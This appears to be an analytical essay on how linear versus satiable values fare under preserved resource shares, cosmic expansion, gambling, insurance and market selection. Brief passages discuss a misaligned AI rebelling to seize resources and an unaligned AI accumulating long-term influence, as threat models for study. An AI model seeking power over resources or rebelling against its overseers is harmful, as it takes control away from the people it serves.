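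Suppose two groups with 1% and 2% of all resources each want the Earth more than anything else, and an auction decides who gets it. The group with 2% can always outbid the other, whether the total is one planet's economy or 20 billion galaxies, because growth makes both bidders richer and raises the price. The poorer group's fulfilment therefore depends on how its share compares with the shares of rivals who want the same thing, not on whether $sN$ exceeds some fixed amount. If no richer group wants the Earth much, the poorer one may get it for very little. Some groups might accept a perfect copy, which would make the good plentiful, but others value the original for its history.

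Growth fails in another way when a group's needs rise with its rivals' wealth. A community may want its members to live about as well as their neighbours, or to keep up in education and status. Suppose its satiation level is a fixed fraction $c$ of everything the other groups own, so that $a = c(1-s)N$. Then

$$\frac{sN}{a} = \frac{s}{c(1-s)}$$

and the total has cancelled, just as it does for a linear value. With a 1% share and $c$ equal to a thousandth, the group has about ten times its satiation level and wants for almost nothing. With $c$ equal to a tenth, its fulfilment is below 0.1 and stays there however rich everyone becomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future in which some groups live short, natural human lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones. A group that minds such a gap may find that growth makes its position worse, if its rivals put the new wealth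 to better use.

The same thing happens if the number of people to provide for grows with the economy. The 5% that pays for a basic income in the cornucopia example assumes a fixed population. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, and that a state that promised to support every child would soon run out of money if parents could create as many as they liked. One remedy they mention is to require parents to set aside enough to support each new mind before creating it. Without such a rule, "a good life for every member" has no satiation level.

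A group may have to use part of its guaranteed share to defend the rest. If defence takes a fixed amount, such as five galaxies, a group with 20 galaxies keeps 15, which is still enough to satiate it, but a group with only one galaxy does not have enough to defend itself.

If the resources a group needs for defence instead rise with what rivals could use against it, there is a minimum viable share. Suppose a group must match one millionth of everyone else's resources, or about 20,000 galaxies, to be safe. A group with 1% of the total would use a ten-thousandth of what it owns, which matters little whether its value is linear or satiable. The group with 20 galaxies would need a thousand times what it has, even though its wants are modest. The true fraction depends on whether attack or defence is easier between stars, which nobody knows.

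According to Ord, after about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have separated the clusters of galaxies so completely that nothing can pass between them. Until then, war or ideology can still spread from one cluster to another. After that, a group that is alone in its cluster can stop spending resources on protection against outsiders.

A satiable group can also lose much of its fulfilment through its own mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more natural bounded views count good and bad things separately, each with its own diminishing returns, and then add the two results. Suppose a group has 20 galaxies, and one of them turns out to be as bad as each of the others is good. The 19 good galaxies give the group almost the full value of 1, but the bad one subtracts 0.63, so its fulfilment is about 0.37. A linear group with the same 5% error rate loses only a tenth of what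 its share could have given it.

The satiable group has to be more careful when it has more resources, because if it uses 200 million galaxies, an error rate of one in 200 million does the same damage. Its best policy would be to leave nearly all of them empty. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, whereas a linear group would give up nearly everything.

### A small fraction of a very large amount

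The group in the example has a fulfilment of only 0.01, but it still has 200 million galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars within reach could support something like $10^{35}$ human lives before they burn out, and they assume far fewer stars than Ord does. One percent of that is $10^{33}$ lives, or about $10^{23}$ for every person now alive, and if the group values happy lives, it can create all of them.

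The fraction is small only because the best feasible outcome is so much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill's worked example gives the common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, a score of 0.8 on bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, where 0.0001 stands in for some tiny positive number. They say that many futures that score poorly on their measure would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

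Fulfilment also doesn't show how much a linear group gains from growth. If faster ships raise the total from 20 million galaxies to 20 billion, a group with 1% goes from 200,000 galaxies to 200 million. That is a thousand times better by the group's own standards, but its fulfilment stays at 0.01. Comparing futures with different totals requires a fixed denominator. If 20 billion galaxies count as 1 in both futures, the group goes from 0.00001 to 0.01.

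The shortfall still matters to the linear group, which values the 99% it doesn't have at 99 times what it has. It would therefore be a mistake to tell the group that it has plenty and should be content, even though its holdings are large enough to give it reason to be glad of the guarantee.

The equation of fulfilment with share also assumes that the other 99% is worthless to the group. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same proviso when they calculate that a perfect society confined to the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of what is possible: this is true only if nobody would otherwise put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. Suppose the other groups' projects happen to achieve, per galaxy, a fraction $e$ of what the linear group could achieve there. If its value is separable, then

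$$F = s + (1-s)e$$

With $s$ at 1% and $e$ at 1%, fulfilment nearly doubles to about 0.02. With $e$ at 10% it is about 0.11, and most of the value the group gets comes from people who weren't trying to provide it. A small linear group may gain more from neighbours whose tastes slightly overlap with its own than from a slightly larger share. But if the best uses of matter are many times better than ordinary good ones, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, $e$ will usually be tiny and fulfilment will be close to $s$.

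### What delay costs

Because space is expanding, the total shrinks while people wait. Ord calculates that about three galaxies pass out of reach every year, which is one part in five billion of the affectable universe. The group with 1% therefore loses about one galaxy every 33 years.

In the following table, every group waits equally long before expanding, so shares stay the same. The loss figures come from Ord. Fulfilment is measured against the best outcome that was feasible at the start.

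| Delay in years | Fraction of galaxies lost | Linear value, 1% share | Satiable value, 1% share | Satiable value, one-in-a-billion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% | 0.009998 | Practically 1 | Practically 1 |
| 100 million | 2% | 0.0098 | Practically 1 | Practically 1 |
| 1 billion | 20% | 0.008 | Practically 1 | Practically 1 |
| 10 billion | 80% | 0.002 | Practically 1 | 0.98 |
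| 150 billion | All but 55 galaxies | 0.00000000003 | 0.42 | 0.00000006 |

A linear group loses some value every year as total resources shrink. A satiable group loses almost nothing until its share no longer covers its satiation level, and then it loses nearly everything. With a 1% share, this happens only near the very end, when the Local Group is all that remains and the satiable group has about half a galaxy.

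*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) puts the closing date at about ten times the universe's present age, which agrees well with Ord's estimate. It also suggests reducing the loss by moving before then to a rich cluster, where gravity holds together the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways. One percent of such a cluster is equivalent to ten Milky Ways. That would be enough to satisfy the satiable group permanently, but the linear group would still have lost almost everything it could have had.

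Even for a linear group, the yearly loss is a poor reason to hurry. Ord points out that waiting a year makes up for the loss if it brings an improvement of one part in five billion in the speed of ships, the chance of surviving to launch, or the quality of what people build in each galaxy. The loss from a million years of reflection would be 0.02%, so a linear group that expected to use its galaxies even 0.1% better as a result should wait.

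The yearly loss will be different if the expansion of space isn't accelerating as the standard model of cosmology implies. Stars also radiate energy while people wait, but Ord thinks this waste would be insignificant if a civilisation could extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, because starlight carries away less than a thousandth of a star's mass.

The assumption that everyone waits together matters most. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world that lets whoever arrives first claim the resources of space. Under that rule, a group that paused for a million years would lose its whole share to groups that hadn't paused. The loss would be as small as one part in five thousand only if some agreement or authority reserved each group's share while it thought.

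Linear groups also need the guarantee to last longer than satiable groups do. Ord estimates that even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90%. Half of a linear group's value may therefore depend on its share surviving for more than 30 billion years. A satiable group whose share includes a few nearby galaxies could have nearly everything it wants long before then.

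However, some satiable values are far more urgent than any linear one. A group that wants very good lives for the people now alive needs the necessary wealth and medicine within those people's lifetimes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the appeal of a path to advanced AI may depend on whether it is fast enough to save the lives of those judging it, if they care a great deal about their own survival, or the lives of their family, if they care a great deal about their family's. If progress were delayed by a century, the linear group would lose one part in 50 million of its galaxies, while the group that cares about people now alive could lose almost everything it wants because nearly all of those people would be dead.

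## What changes if shares are preserved only on average?

A group has the same expected share whether it is certain to control 10% of all resources or has a 10% chance of controlling everything and a 90% chance of controlling nothing. If its value is linear, it is indifferent between the two. If its value is satiable and $a$ is one galaxy, as in the earlier examples, the certain 10% gives it 2 billion galaxies and practically everything it wants, while the gamble gives it an expected fulfilment of 0.1.

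The table compares four arrangements with an expected share of 10%.

| What the group receives | Linear value | Satiable value | Superlinear value, $V = x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for certain | 0.1 | Practically 1 | 0.01 |
| 5% or 15%, equally likely | 0.1 | Practically 1 | 0.0125 |
| 20% or nothing, equally likely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Everything with probability 10%, otherwise nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

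The satiable group minds the chance of ending up with almost nothing, but not uncertainty itself, since it does equally well in the first two rows. It would trade the gamble in the last row, which yields 2 billion galaxies on average, for a guaranteed ninth of a galaxy.

A guarantee about expected shares is therefore enough for linear values but not for satiable ones. Taylor's theorem guarantees only an expected share, so it is not enough for satiable values.

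Superlinear groups prefer the gamble, though Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks such agents are rare.

### How fair bets turn a share into all or nothing

A group's share can keep changing even if competition preserves it on average. Mathematicians call a random quantity a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. For a share $s_t$ after $t$ rounds of competition,

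$$E[s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t] = s_t$$

A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair. Imagine that a group with 10% of all resources repeatedly stakes one percentage point on a fair coin toss, and stops only when it has everything or nothing. Let $p_k$ be its chance of ending with everything when it holds $k$ percent. The next toss takes it to $k-1$ or $k+1$ with equal probability, so

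$$p_k = \frac{p_{k-1} + p_{k+1}}{2}$$

Each chance is halfway between its neighbours, so the chances lie on a straight line from $p_0 = 0$ to $p_{100} = 1$. The group wins everything with probability 10%. On average, it takes 900 tosses for the group to win or lose everything. Larger or smaller stakes wouldn't change the probability of winning. As long as the bets are fair, the group's expected final share is 10%, so if it can only end with 0 or 100%, its chance of ending with 100% must be 10%.

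Enough fair bets can therefore move the outcome from the first row of the table to the last. A linear group loses nothing on average, but a satiable group loses nine tenths of its fulfilment.

Bostrom and colleagues expect that advanced AI could reshuffle wealth and power more drastically than people are used to, because rapid technological change rewards lucky bets and ruins established firms. They distinguish two kinds of reshuffling. One preserves shares on average, like an ordinary lottery in which people who hold more tickets can expect to win more. The other is like drawing names from an urn and swapping places, so what people can expect afterwards doesn't depend on what they had before. If a thousand people did this, someone who owned 10% of everything could expect only 0.1% afterwards. Even a linear group would object to that if it started out richer than average.

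A group can protect itself from the lottery kind of risk by diversifying. If it owns 10% of every company, it still has 10% whichever company wins. Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles. Some assets, such as secret start-ups or stakes in a national economy, aren't for sale or are costly to find. A country that depends on one industry can't quickly switch to others, and much of the gain from a new kind of asset may be over by the time it is visibly rising. Military power is also hard to diversify. They add that an upstart who wins an enormous bet could overtake even a perfectly diversified leader. The leader would then lose its rank, but it would lose part of its share only if it owned too little of the winning bet.

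A satiable group can protect itself more easily, because it only needs to keep a small reserve out of its bets. If it sets aside 20 of its 2 billion galaxies and loses the rest gambling, its fulfilment is still 0.999999998. Fluctuations in its share are therefore dangerous only if they can reduce the reserve, as a war or a seizure of property could.

### When the bets are favourable

Linear and satiable groups bet very differently when the odds are better than fair, as they usually are for investments. For example, a bet might double the stake with probability 60% and otherwise lose it. A group that stakes everything each round multiplies its holdings by 1.2 per round on average, and by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, over ten rounds. But it has anything left only if it wins all ten, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

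The usual alternative is the Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, under which a bettor chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of its holdings. If $p$ is the chance of winning and $f$ is the fraction staked, the bettor maximises

$$p \log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The maximum is at $f = 2p - 1$, so with a 60% chance of winning, the bettor stakes 20% each time.

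| After ten rounds | Stake everything | Stake 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average holdings, as a multiple of the start | 6.2 | 1.48 |
| Median holdings | 0 | 1.22 |
| Best case | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.11 |
| Chance of having anything left | 0.6% | 100% |

A group that wants the highest average holdings stakes everything, even though this will almost certainly ruin it. A group with the value $V = \log x$ follows the Kelly rule exactly. A satiable group with $V = 1 - e^{-x/a}$ does best by staking about $0.2a$ each time, however much it owns. If $a$ is one galaxy, the group stakes about a fifth of a galaxy whether it owns ten galaxies or 2 billion.

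It doesn't follow that linear groups should always bet everything, because doing so can raise a group's expected holdings while lowering its expected share. Suppose a linear group starts with 10% of all resources, and many owners who follow the Kelly rule on separate bets hold the other 90%. After ten rounds, the Kelly owners' combined holdings have grown by a factor of about 1.48. If the linear group stakes everything each time, it has a 0.6% chance of owning almost all resources and otherwise owns nothing. Its expected holdings increase sixfold, but its expected share falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If it had followed the Kelly rule too, its expected share would still be almost 10%.

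Which average the linear group should maximise depends on what the resources will eventually be used for. If the groups are betting for galaxies that nobody would otherwise reach, every galaxy won adds to the total, so the linear group should maximise its average holdings. If the groups are accumulating wealth that they will later use to divide a fixed number of galaxies, the linear group should maximise its average share, and staking everything is a bad mistake even by its own standards.

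The mistake disappears if the group starts out very small. A group with a millionth of all resources raises its expected share about fourfold by staking everything, because even ten wins in a row would leave it with only 0.07% of the total, too little for the total to limit its winnings. In this model, extreme risk-taking benefits groups that are tiny and have linear values.

The group with 10% could also split its holdings into 1,000 parts and stake each part entirely on a separate series of bets. About six parts would survive, each 1,024 times its original size, and the group's expected share would rise to roughly 30%. If its rivals copied the method, no group's share would rise on average. Splitting also works only if the bets are independent, since otherwise one war or failed technology could ruin all 1,000 parts at once.

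### Risks that fall on everyone

A rival gets the resources when a group loses a bet against it, but nobody gets them if a bet ends in extinction. In that case the contest is no longer unit-sum, so Taylor's theorem doesn't cover it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice of this kind for the whole world. One option is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The other guarantees the common-sense utopia, the happy society confined to the solar system. On a linear view, a near-best future has a value of at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.000009. The utopia uses about one star out of $10^{22}$, so the gamble is worth almost $10^{17}$ times as much. On a bounded view that gives the utopia a value of 0.8, the utopia is worth about 80,000 times as much as the gamble.

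Preserving shares doesn't settle this disagreement. If a linear group will hold 1% of whatever future results, both options are worth a hundredth of what they would be worth if it held everything, so it still prefers the gamble. A satiable group that would be content with its part of the solar system still prefers safety. Each group can choose its own exposure to a bet over shares, but a decision about extinction risk applies to all of them.

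A small guaranteed share may not make a linear group safe for others either. Suppose a linear group has 1% of resources and places no value on what others do with the rest. It could try to seize everything, with a 2% chance of success and a 98% chance of destroying the world. Its average fulfilment would be 0.02 if it tried and 0.01 if it didn't, so by its own standards it should try. For a satiable group in the same position, trying would reduce average fulfilment from practically 1 to 0.02. Partly for this reason, Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing returns, so that a misaligned system would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a low chance of a successful rebellion.

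Christiano counts "recklessness" among the exceptions to strategy-stealing. A group that accepts risks to everyone can gain ground on more careful rivals, who can copy its strategy only by accepting those risks too. How much risk a group will accept depends on what it stands to gain. If a dangerous project would raise its share from $s$ to $s'$ but bring a probability $q$ of extinction, a linear group gains on average when

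$$(1-q)\,s' > s, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 1 - \frac{s}{s'}$$

A linear group would accept almost a 50% chance of extinction to go from 1% to 2% of resources, but less than a 2% chance to go from 50% to 51%, because a group with half the resources has more to lose. A satiable group that already has several times its satiation level would accept practically no risk for any increase.

Recklessness may distort shares less than these figures suggest. A project whose only effect is to make extinction more likely is bad for every group, because each loses the fraction $q$ of its expected value whether that value is linear or satiable. If a project does benefit its owner, the others can often afford to pay for its cancellation. Suppose the group with 1% could double its share through a project with a 10% chance of destroying the world. Its expected share would rise to 1.8%, so a payment of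 slightly more than 0.8% of all resources would be enough to stop the project. The other groups would keep about 98.2% for certain if they paid, compared with a 90% chance of 98%, or 88.2% on average, if the project went ahead. But a policy of paying gives every small group a reason to think up dangerous projects, so a ban that the majority can enforce would be better.

Some philosophers hold that people who choose on behalf of others should follow those others' attitudes to risk, and should avoid risk if they don't know what those attitudes are. Applied to future people, this principle seems to protect satiable groups from the gambles of linear ones. But Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that others have used it to argue that a cautious chooser might put less weight on preventing extinction, because continued survival carries a serious risk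 of a very bad future. Mogensen objects to this argument, but risk avoidance still favours survival only if the bad futures are unlikely enough or not much worse than extinction.

### Insurance and the spreading of power

Groups with diminishing returns can protect themselves from private bets by agreeing to share the winnings. Bostrom and colleagues argue for doing so on the grounds that nobody yet knows when or where people will create advanced AI, or who will control it. Most people value additional wealth less as they get richer, so they would benefit from an insurance scheme that redistributed some of the winners' gains to everyone else. They have to agree on it before they know who will win, because afterwards the winner has no reason to join.

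Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power. Most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the average is one life in both cases. They conclude that a good arrangement would spread power widely enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for example through inalienable rights.

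The protection can require very few resources. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of winning all 20 billion galaxies, they can agree beforehand that the winner will give each loser five. This raises a satiable group's expected fulfilment from 0.1 to about 0.994, while the winner gives up only 45 galaxies.

A linear group would be indifferent to this scheme. It has a 10% chance of losing 45 galaxies and a 90% chance of gaining five, so its expected loss and expected gain are both 4.5. It would join if offered a little extra, or sell insurance to the satiable groups at a profit. It would oppose a scheme that wasted resources. If administration used up 1% of the total, the linear group would lose 1% of its expected value and get nothing in return, while the satiable groups would hardly notice.

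A group that wants power over as many lives as possible would likewise be indifferent between certain control of one life and a 10% chance of controlling ten. Bostrom and colleagues' argument is about what most people want, so it doesn't apply to a group whose returns don't diminish as most people's do.

One argument for distributing power widely is that the linear group could be wrong about what is valuable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral view. This matters a great deal if the correct view is satiable, because a small share of resources may be enough to fulfil it, but it matters less if the correct view is linear. Suppose the correct view is linear and one person in a thousand holds it. If power is spread evenly, the view gets 0.1% of resources for certain. If one randomly chosen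 person gets everything, the view has a 0.1% chance of getting everything, which has the same expected value on a linear view. For linear values, the case for spreading power therefore needs a reason other than representation, such as the bargains that many holders of power could make or the chance that the few who seize power would be worse than average.

The linear group does have a strong reason to settle if the contest would destroy resources. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division, roughly in line with each side's chance of winning, to a war. Each side is then certain to get the share it would have won on average by fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, two equally strong linear groups can each expect 40% of the original total from fighting, but 50% from dividing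 it in advance.

Groups with diminishing returns would compromise even if fighting used up no resources. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems race against animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future. If total victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat is worth 0, the race is worth 50 to each. A compromise could remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, and Tomasik supposes it would be worth about 60 to each side.

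A settlement like this can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning, since each may demand more than the other will concede. It can also fail after the contest, when the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues warn that drastic reshuffling is hardest to insure against when it involves large-scale violations of contracts and property rights. A satiable group therefore needs a guarantee that the winner cannot revoke, while a linear group would do just as well on average with a fair lottery and no guarantee.

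## Do satiable values lose their share to linear ones over time?

The comparisons so far have assumed that a group's share doesn't depend on its values. But a group that wants good lives for its present members has to spend resources on them, and it can't also invest what it spends. Christiano lists this as an exception to strategy-stealing, under "other preferences". Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the long-term future, while humans control 99% but devote only a tenth of it to this. Christiano thinks the AI might then end up with 10% of the influence. If influence is strictly proportional to the resources devoted to it, the AI gets $1/(1+9.9)$, or about 9%.

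He replies by counting only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. Someone who cares mainly about the present then has little weight from the start, and strategy-stealing works as before among the remaining preferences. The AI gets a one-time advantage, which a majority might take back, for example by taxing savers. In this example, a single 89% tax on the AI's savings, paid to the humans, would bring the AI's share back to 1%.

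Wei Dai called this reply "too glib". People's neglect of the long term was a mistake if, on reflection, they would wish they had cared more about it. In that case, even a single loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, and he wasn't sure it would happen only once.

The size of a single loss depends on how much of their resources humans invest. If they invest a tenth, they finish with 91% instead of 99%, which is a modest loss even for a linear value. If they invest a hundredth, they finish with about half, and if a thousandth, with 9%.

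A comment under the essay notes that the AI may gain this advantage more than once if people's values are inconsistent over time. People's losses would then be much larger. Suppose they spend nine tenths of what they have and resolve to save the rest, but do the same again each generation. The AI's share rises from 1% to 9% after the first round, 50% after the second and 91% after the third.

In his reply to Wei Dai, Christiano says he also worries that people won't understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI will give them new opportunities to ruin it. He is particularly concerned that they will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. That would do more damage than consuming the resources. If humans consumed 10 of their 99 units, the AI's share would rise from 1% to 1.1%, but if they gave it those 10 units, its share would rise to 11%.

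### Spending a fraction or a fixed amount

Whether the loss happens once depends on how a group's spending changes as it gets richer. Suppose two groups start with 100 units each, and invested wealth grows by 5% a year. One group consumes nothing. If the other consumes 1% of its wealth every year, its wealth grows by only 4%, and its share after $t$ years is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + (1.05/1.04)^t}$$

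If the spender instead consumes a fixed 1 unit a year, its wealth after $t$ years is $20 + 80 \times 1.05^t$. Its rival has $100 \times 1.05^t$, so the spender's share approaches $80/180$, or about 44%.

| Years | Share if it consumes 1% of its wealth a year | Holdings | Share if it consumes 1 unit a year | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 50 | 38% | 711 | 45% | 937 |
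| 100 | 28% | 5,050 | 44% | 10,500 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 33 billion | 44% | 3.1 trillion |

Spending is the same in the first year, but the long-run results are very different. At 5% growth, 20 units yield 1 unit a year forever, so a group that spends a fixed amount has in effect set aside 20 units for its own needs. Those 20 units are Christiano's one-time loss, and the group's other 80 grow as fast as its rival's resources. A group that spends a fixed fraction has set nothing aside for the distant future, because the present value of everything it will ever consume equals its entire wealth.

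Satiable groups should be closer to the second model, because extra wealth gives their members no reason to consume more once they have what they want. But the one-time loss is small only if the group is rich compared with its needs. A group that started with 20 units would consume all its growth, so its share would shrink toward zero, and one that started with 15 would run out of money in the 29th year.

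A satiable group that has plenty also has little reason to invest its surplus well. With 10,500 units and needs that 20 can cover, it might give the rest away or leave it idle. If it does invest, it may take too little risk to keep up. On the earlier bet that wins 60% of the time, it stakes only about $0.2a$ each round, so it gains $0.04a$ on average however much it owns. A rival made up of many owners who follow the Kelly rule on separate bets gains 4% of its wealth each round. If both start with $10a$, after 100 rounds the satiable group has $14a$ on average and its rival has about $505a$. The satiable group's share falls from 50% to less than 3%, even though it consumes nothing.

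Whether a group's value is satiable doesn't determine how soon the group wants to use its resources. A group that wants a single monument to stand a million years from now has a satiable value, but it has nothing to buy today and can save as much as any AI. A group that wants as many happy lives as possible this century has a linear value but will spend everything at once.

In the model where the loss happens once, a single tax on savers can reverse it, but in the model where a group spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, the tax has to continue. If the two groups start with equal wealth, a yearly transfer of 0.5% of the saver's wealth to the spender would keep their shares equal, since both would then grow by 4.5%. But someone has to have the power to collect the tax. If the spenders start with 60% of all wealth, they lose their majority after about 42 years, so a tax that depends on that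 majority has to be in place before then.

### When a smaller share is enough

After 500 years, the group that consumes 1% a year has lost nearly all its share but owns about 330 million times what it started with. If its value is satiable and its satiation level was within reach at the start, it has practically everything it wants. A group with a linear value and the same history has a fulfilment of 0.008 instead of the 0.5 it could have had.

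The satiable group starts to suffer when growth no longer makes up for its falling share. Suppose the two groups eventually use their wealth to divide 20 billion galaxies, and the satiable group needs about 4.6 galaxies for a fulfilment of 0.99. If they divide the galaxies after 500 years, the satiable group gets about 166 million. Its entitlement would fall below 4.6 galaxies only after about 2,300 years. By then, growth of 5% a year would have multiplied wealth by about $10^{49}$, so growth would almost certainly have ended much earlier.

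When growth ends, consumption has to come out of the stock. A reserve that provides 1 unit a year forever must contain 20 units at 5% growth, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Without growth, no finite reserve is enough, and even a million years of consumption requires a million units, so the satiation level must include everything the group will ever use. If the group with 166 million galaxies kept using up 1% of its remaining galaxies every year, it would have 4.6 left after about 1,700 years. If it used only what it needed, it could still have most of them.

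A falling share can also be dangerous while growth continues, if safety depends on relative strength. Suppose a group is safe only while it has at least a tenth of its rival's resources. The group that consumes 1% a year falls below that level after about 240 years, when it is 12,000 times richer than at the start. If it needs half of its rival's resources, that happens after 72 years. The group that consumes a fixed amount is safe in both cases, because its holdings settle at 80% of its rival's. But if safety requires matching the rival, this group is exposed from the first year. Christiano expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and with gathering resources, though he says he isn't confident of this.

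### What economists have proved about survival in markets

Economists have long asked who ends up with the wealth in a competitive market. Milton Friedman and others argued that firms prosper if they behave as profit maximisers would and lose their resources if they don't. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell, named the general idea the market selection hypothesis and examined when it is true.

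Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, compared traders who follow given rules for saving and investing. If everyone saves the same way, those who follow the Kelly rule eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the winners may not be the traders who predict best. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among traders who discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out the rest.

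A more general theorem came from Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. It covers every allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In such an allocation, whether a trader survives depends only on how much the trader discounts the future and how accurate the trader's beliefs are. The survey by Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, expresses this as a survival index for each trader $i$:

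$$s_i = \log \beta_i - I_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight the trader gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, and $I_i$ measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. For repeated tosses of a coin with a true chance $p$ of heads and a believed chance $q$,

$$I = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when the belief is correct. Traders whose index is lower than someone else's end up consuming almost nothing. For example, suppose the coin is fair, and one trader knows this and has $\beta = 0.95$. Another has $\beta = 0.96$ but thinks the chance of heads is 55%. The second trader wins in the long run, because the extra patience outweighs the small error. If the second trader thought the chance was 60%, the first would win.

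The index makes no mention of how quickly each trader's value levels off. To see why, suppose two traders both have correct beliefs and trader 1 is more patient. They trade until the values they place on a little more consumption, $V_1'$ and $V_2'$, satisfy

$$\frac{V_2'(c_2)}{V_1'(c_1)} = \kappa \left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^t$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their consumption in year $t$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. The right side grows without limit. $V_1'$ can't fall to zero, because trader 1 can't consume more than the total, which is bounded. So $V_2'$ has to grow without limit, and that happens only if trader 2's consumption shrinks to nothing. The shape of the value affects how fast this happens but not the outcome.

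The proof assumes that more consumption is always better, that each addition is worth strictly less than the one before, and that the value of an addition grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds and that people can trade on every possible event.

Linear values violate the assumptions about diminishing returns and about consumption near zero. An impatient linear trader stops consuming altogether at some date, rather than gradually consuming less. If two linear traders are equally patient and have the same beliefs, every division between them is equally efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who survives.

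The argument assumes that more is always better, so it fails if trader 1's value is completely satisfied at some level $a$. $V_1'$ then drops to zero once trader 1 consumes $a$, and the less patient trader can consume whatever is left over. The bounded value $1 - e^{-x/a}$ always rises with $x$, but its marginal value at zero consumption is finite, so an impatient group that holds it can also drop to zero consumption at a definite date.

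The bound on total resources matters most for the question of who loses share. Blume and Easley show what happens without it for values of the form $V = x^\delta/\delta$, with $\delta$ below 1. When $\delta$ is close to 1 the value is nearly linear. When $\delta$ is negative the value rises towards a ceiling, so it is satiable. If total resources grow at a rate $g$, the index becomes

$$s_i + \delta_i\, g$$

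With equal patience and equally good beliefs, the trader with the higher $\delta$ now ends up with almost all consumption. Growth can even outweigh greater patience. If the total grows by 3% a year, a trader with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.95$ eventually displaces one with $\delta = -1$ and $\beta = 0.99$.

This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect satiable groups to lose their share in a growing economy, but they lose it by choice. Suppose both traders are equally patient, the satiable one has $\delta = -1$ and the other has $\delta = 0.5$, and the total again grows by 3% a year. In the long run, the satiable trader's consumption grows by about 0.75% a year, so its share goes to zero even though its consumption keeps rising. By its own standards, it gains from selling claims on a rich future, when extra wealth would mean little to it, in return for more consumption early on.

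If total resources shrink, the advantage reverses. The trader whose value levels off faster takes over, because it gives up more in good times to avoid scarcity later. A satiable group might therefore regain share in the very distant future if usable resources run down.

The assumption that people can trade on every event is also unrealistic over such periods, since nobody sells contracts that depend on who controls a distant galaxy in a million years. Blume and Easley give an example in which only one asset is for sale. One trader knows that money invested in it will double each period, while another wrongly believes it will triple. Because the second trader expects a higher return, he saves more. By the tenth period, the first trader has 2.5% of their joint wealth. He could recover his lost share by betting against the second trader's forecast, but there is no market for that bet.

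These results also take it for granted that traders keep their contracts and nobody seizes anyone else's property.

### Values that favour fast expansion

Carlsmith worries about competition in which that protection is missing or the fastest group takes what it reaches. A group with locust-like values would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Its advantage depends on who owns what it reaches. If two groups set out from the same place at the same time, one of them 1% faster, and the first to arrive at a galaxy owns it, the faster group gets everything. If the slower group sets out 1,000 years earlier, it arrives first only at places within 101,000 years' travel. Near the speed of light, that distance is about the width of the Milky Way. That one galaxy might give a satiable group much of what it wants, but a linear group would have lost almost everything.

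If attack is easier than defence in space, even a group that has settled its galaxies would have to build up weapons to match its rival's. Ordinary rivals can often agree to limit an arms race, but Carlsmith points out that a locust-like group wouldn't, since it enjoys things like building weapons.

Satiable groups may be better able than linear ones to respond. A linear group that burned its galaxies to keep pace would destroy what it was competing for. A satiable group with 200 million galaxies could keep 20, burn the rest, and still be almost as fulfilled. It could therefore copy much of the locust-like strategy if it saw the danger in time and didn't object to the waste.

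A reader commenting on the transcript of the talk guesses there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects. On that view, doing nothing about locust-like groups would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. If the guess is right, the 20% risk of conquest would reduce expected fulfilment by the same fraction for linear and satiable groups. The reader adds that a small group might be able to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, unless somebody was policing every region.

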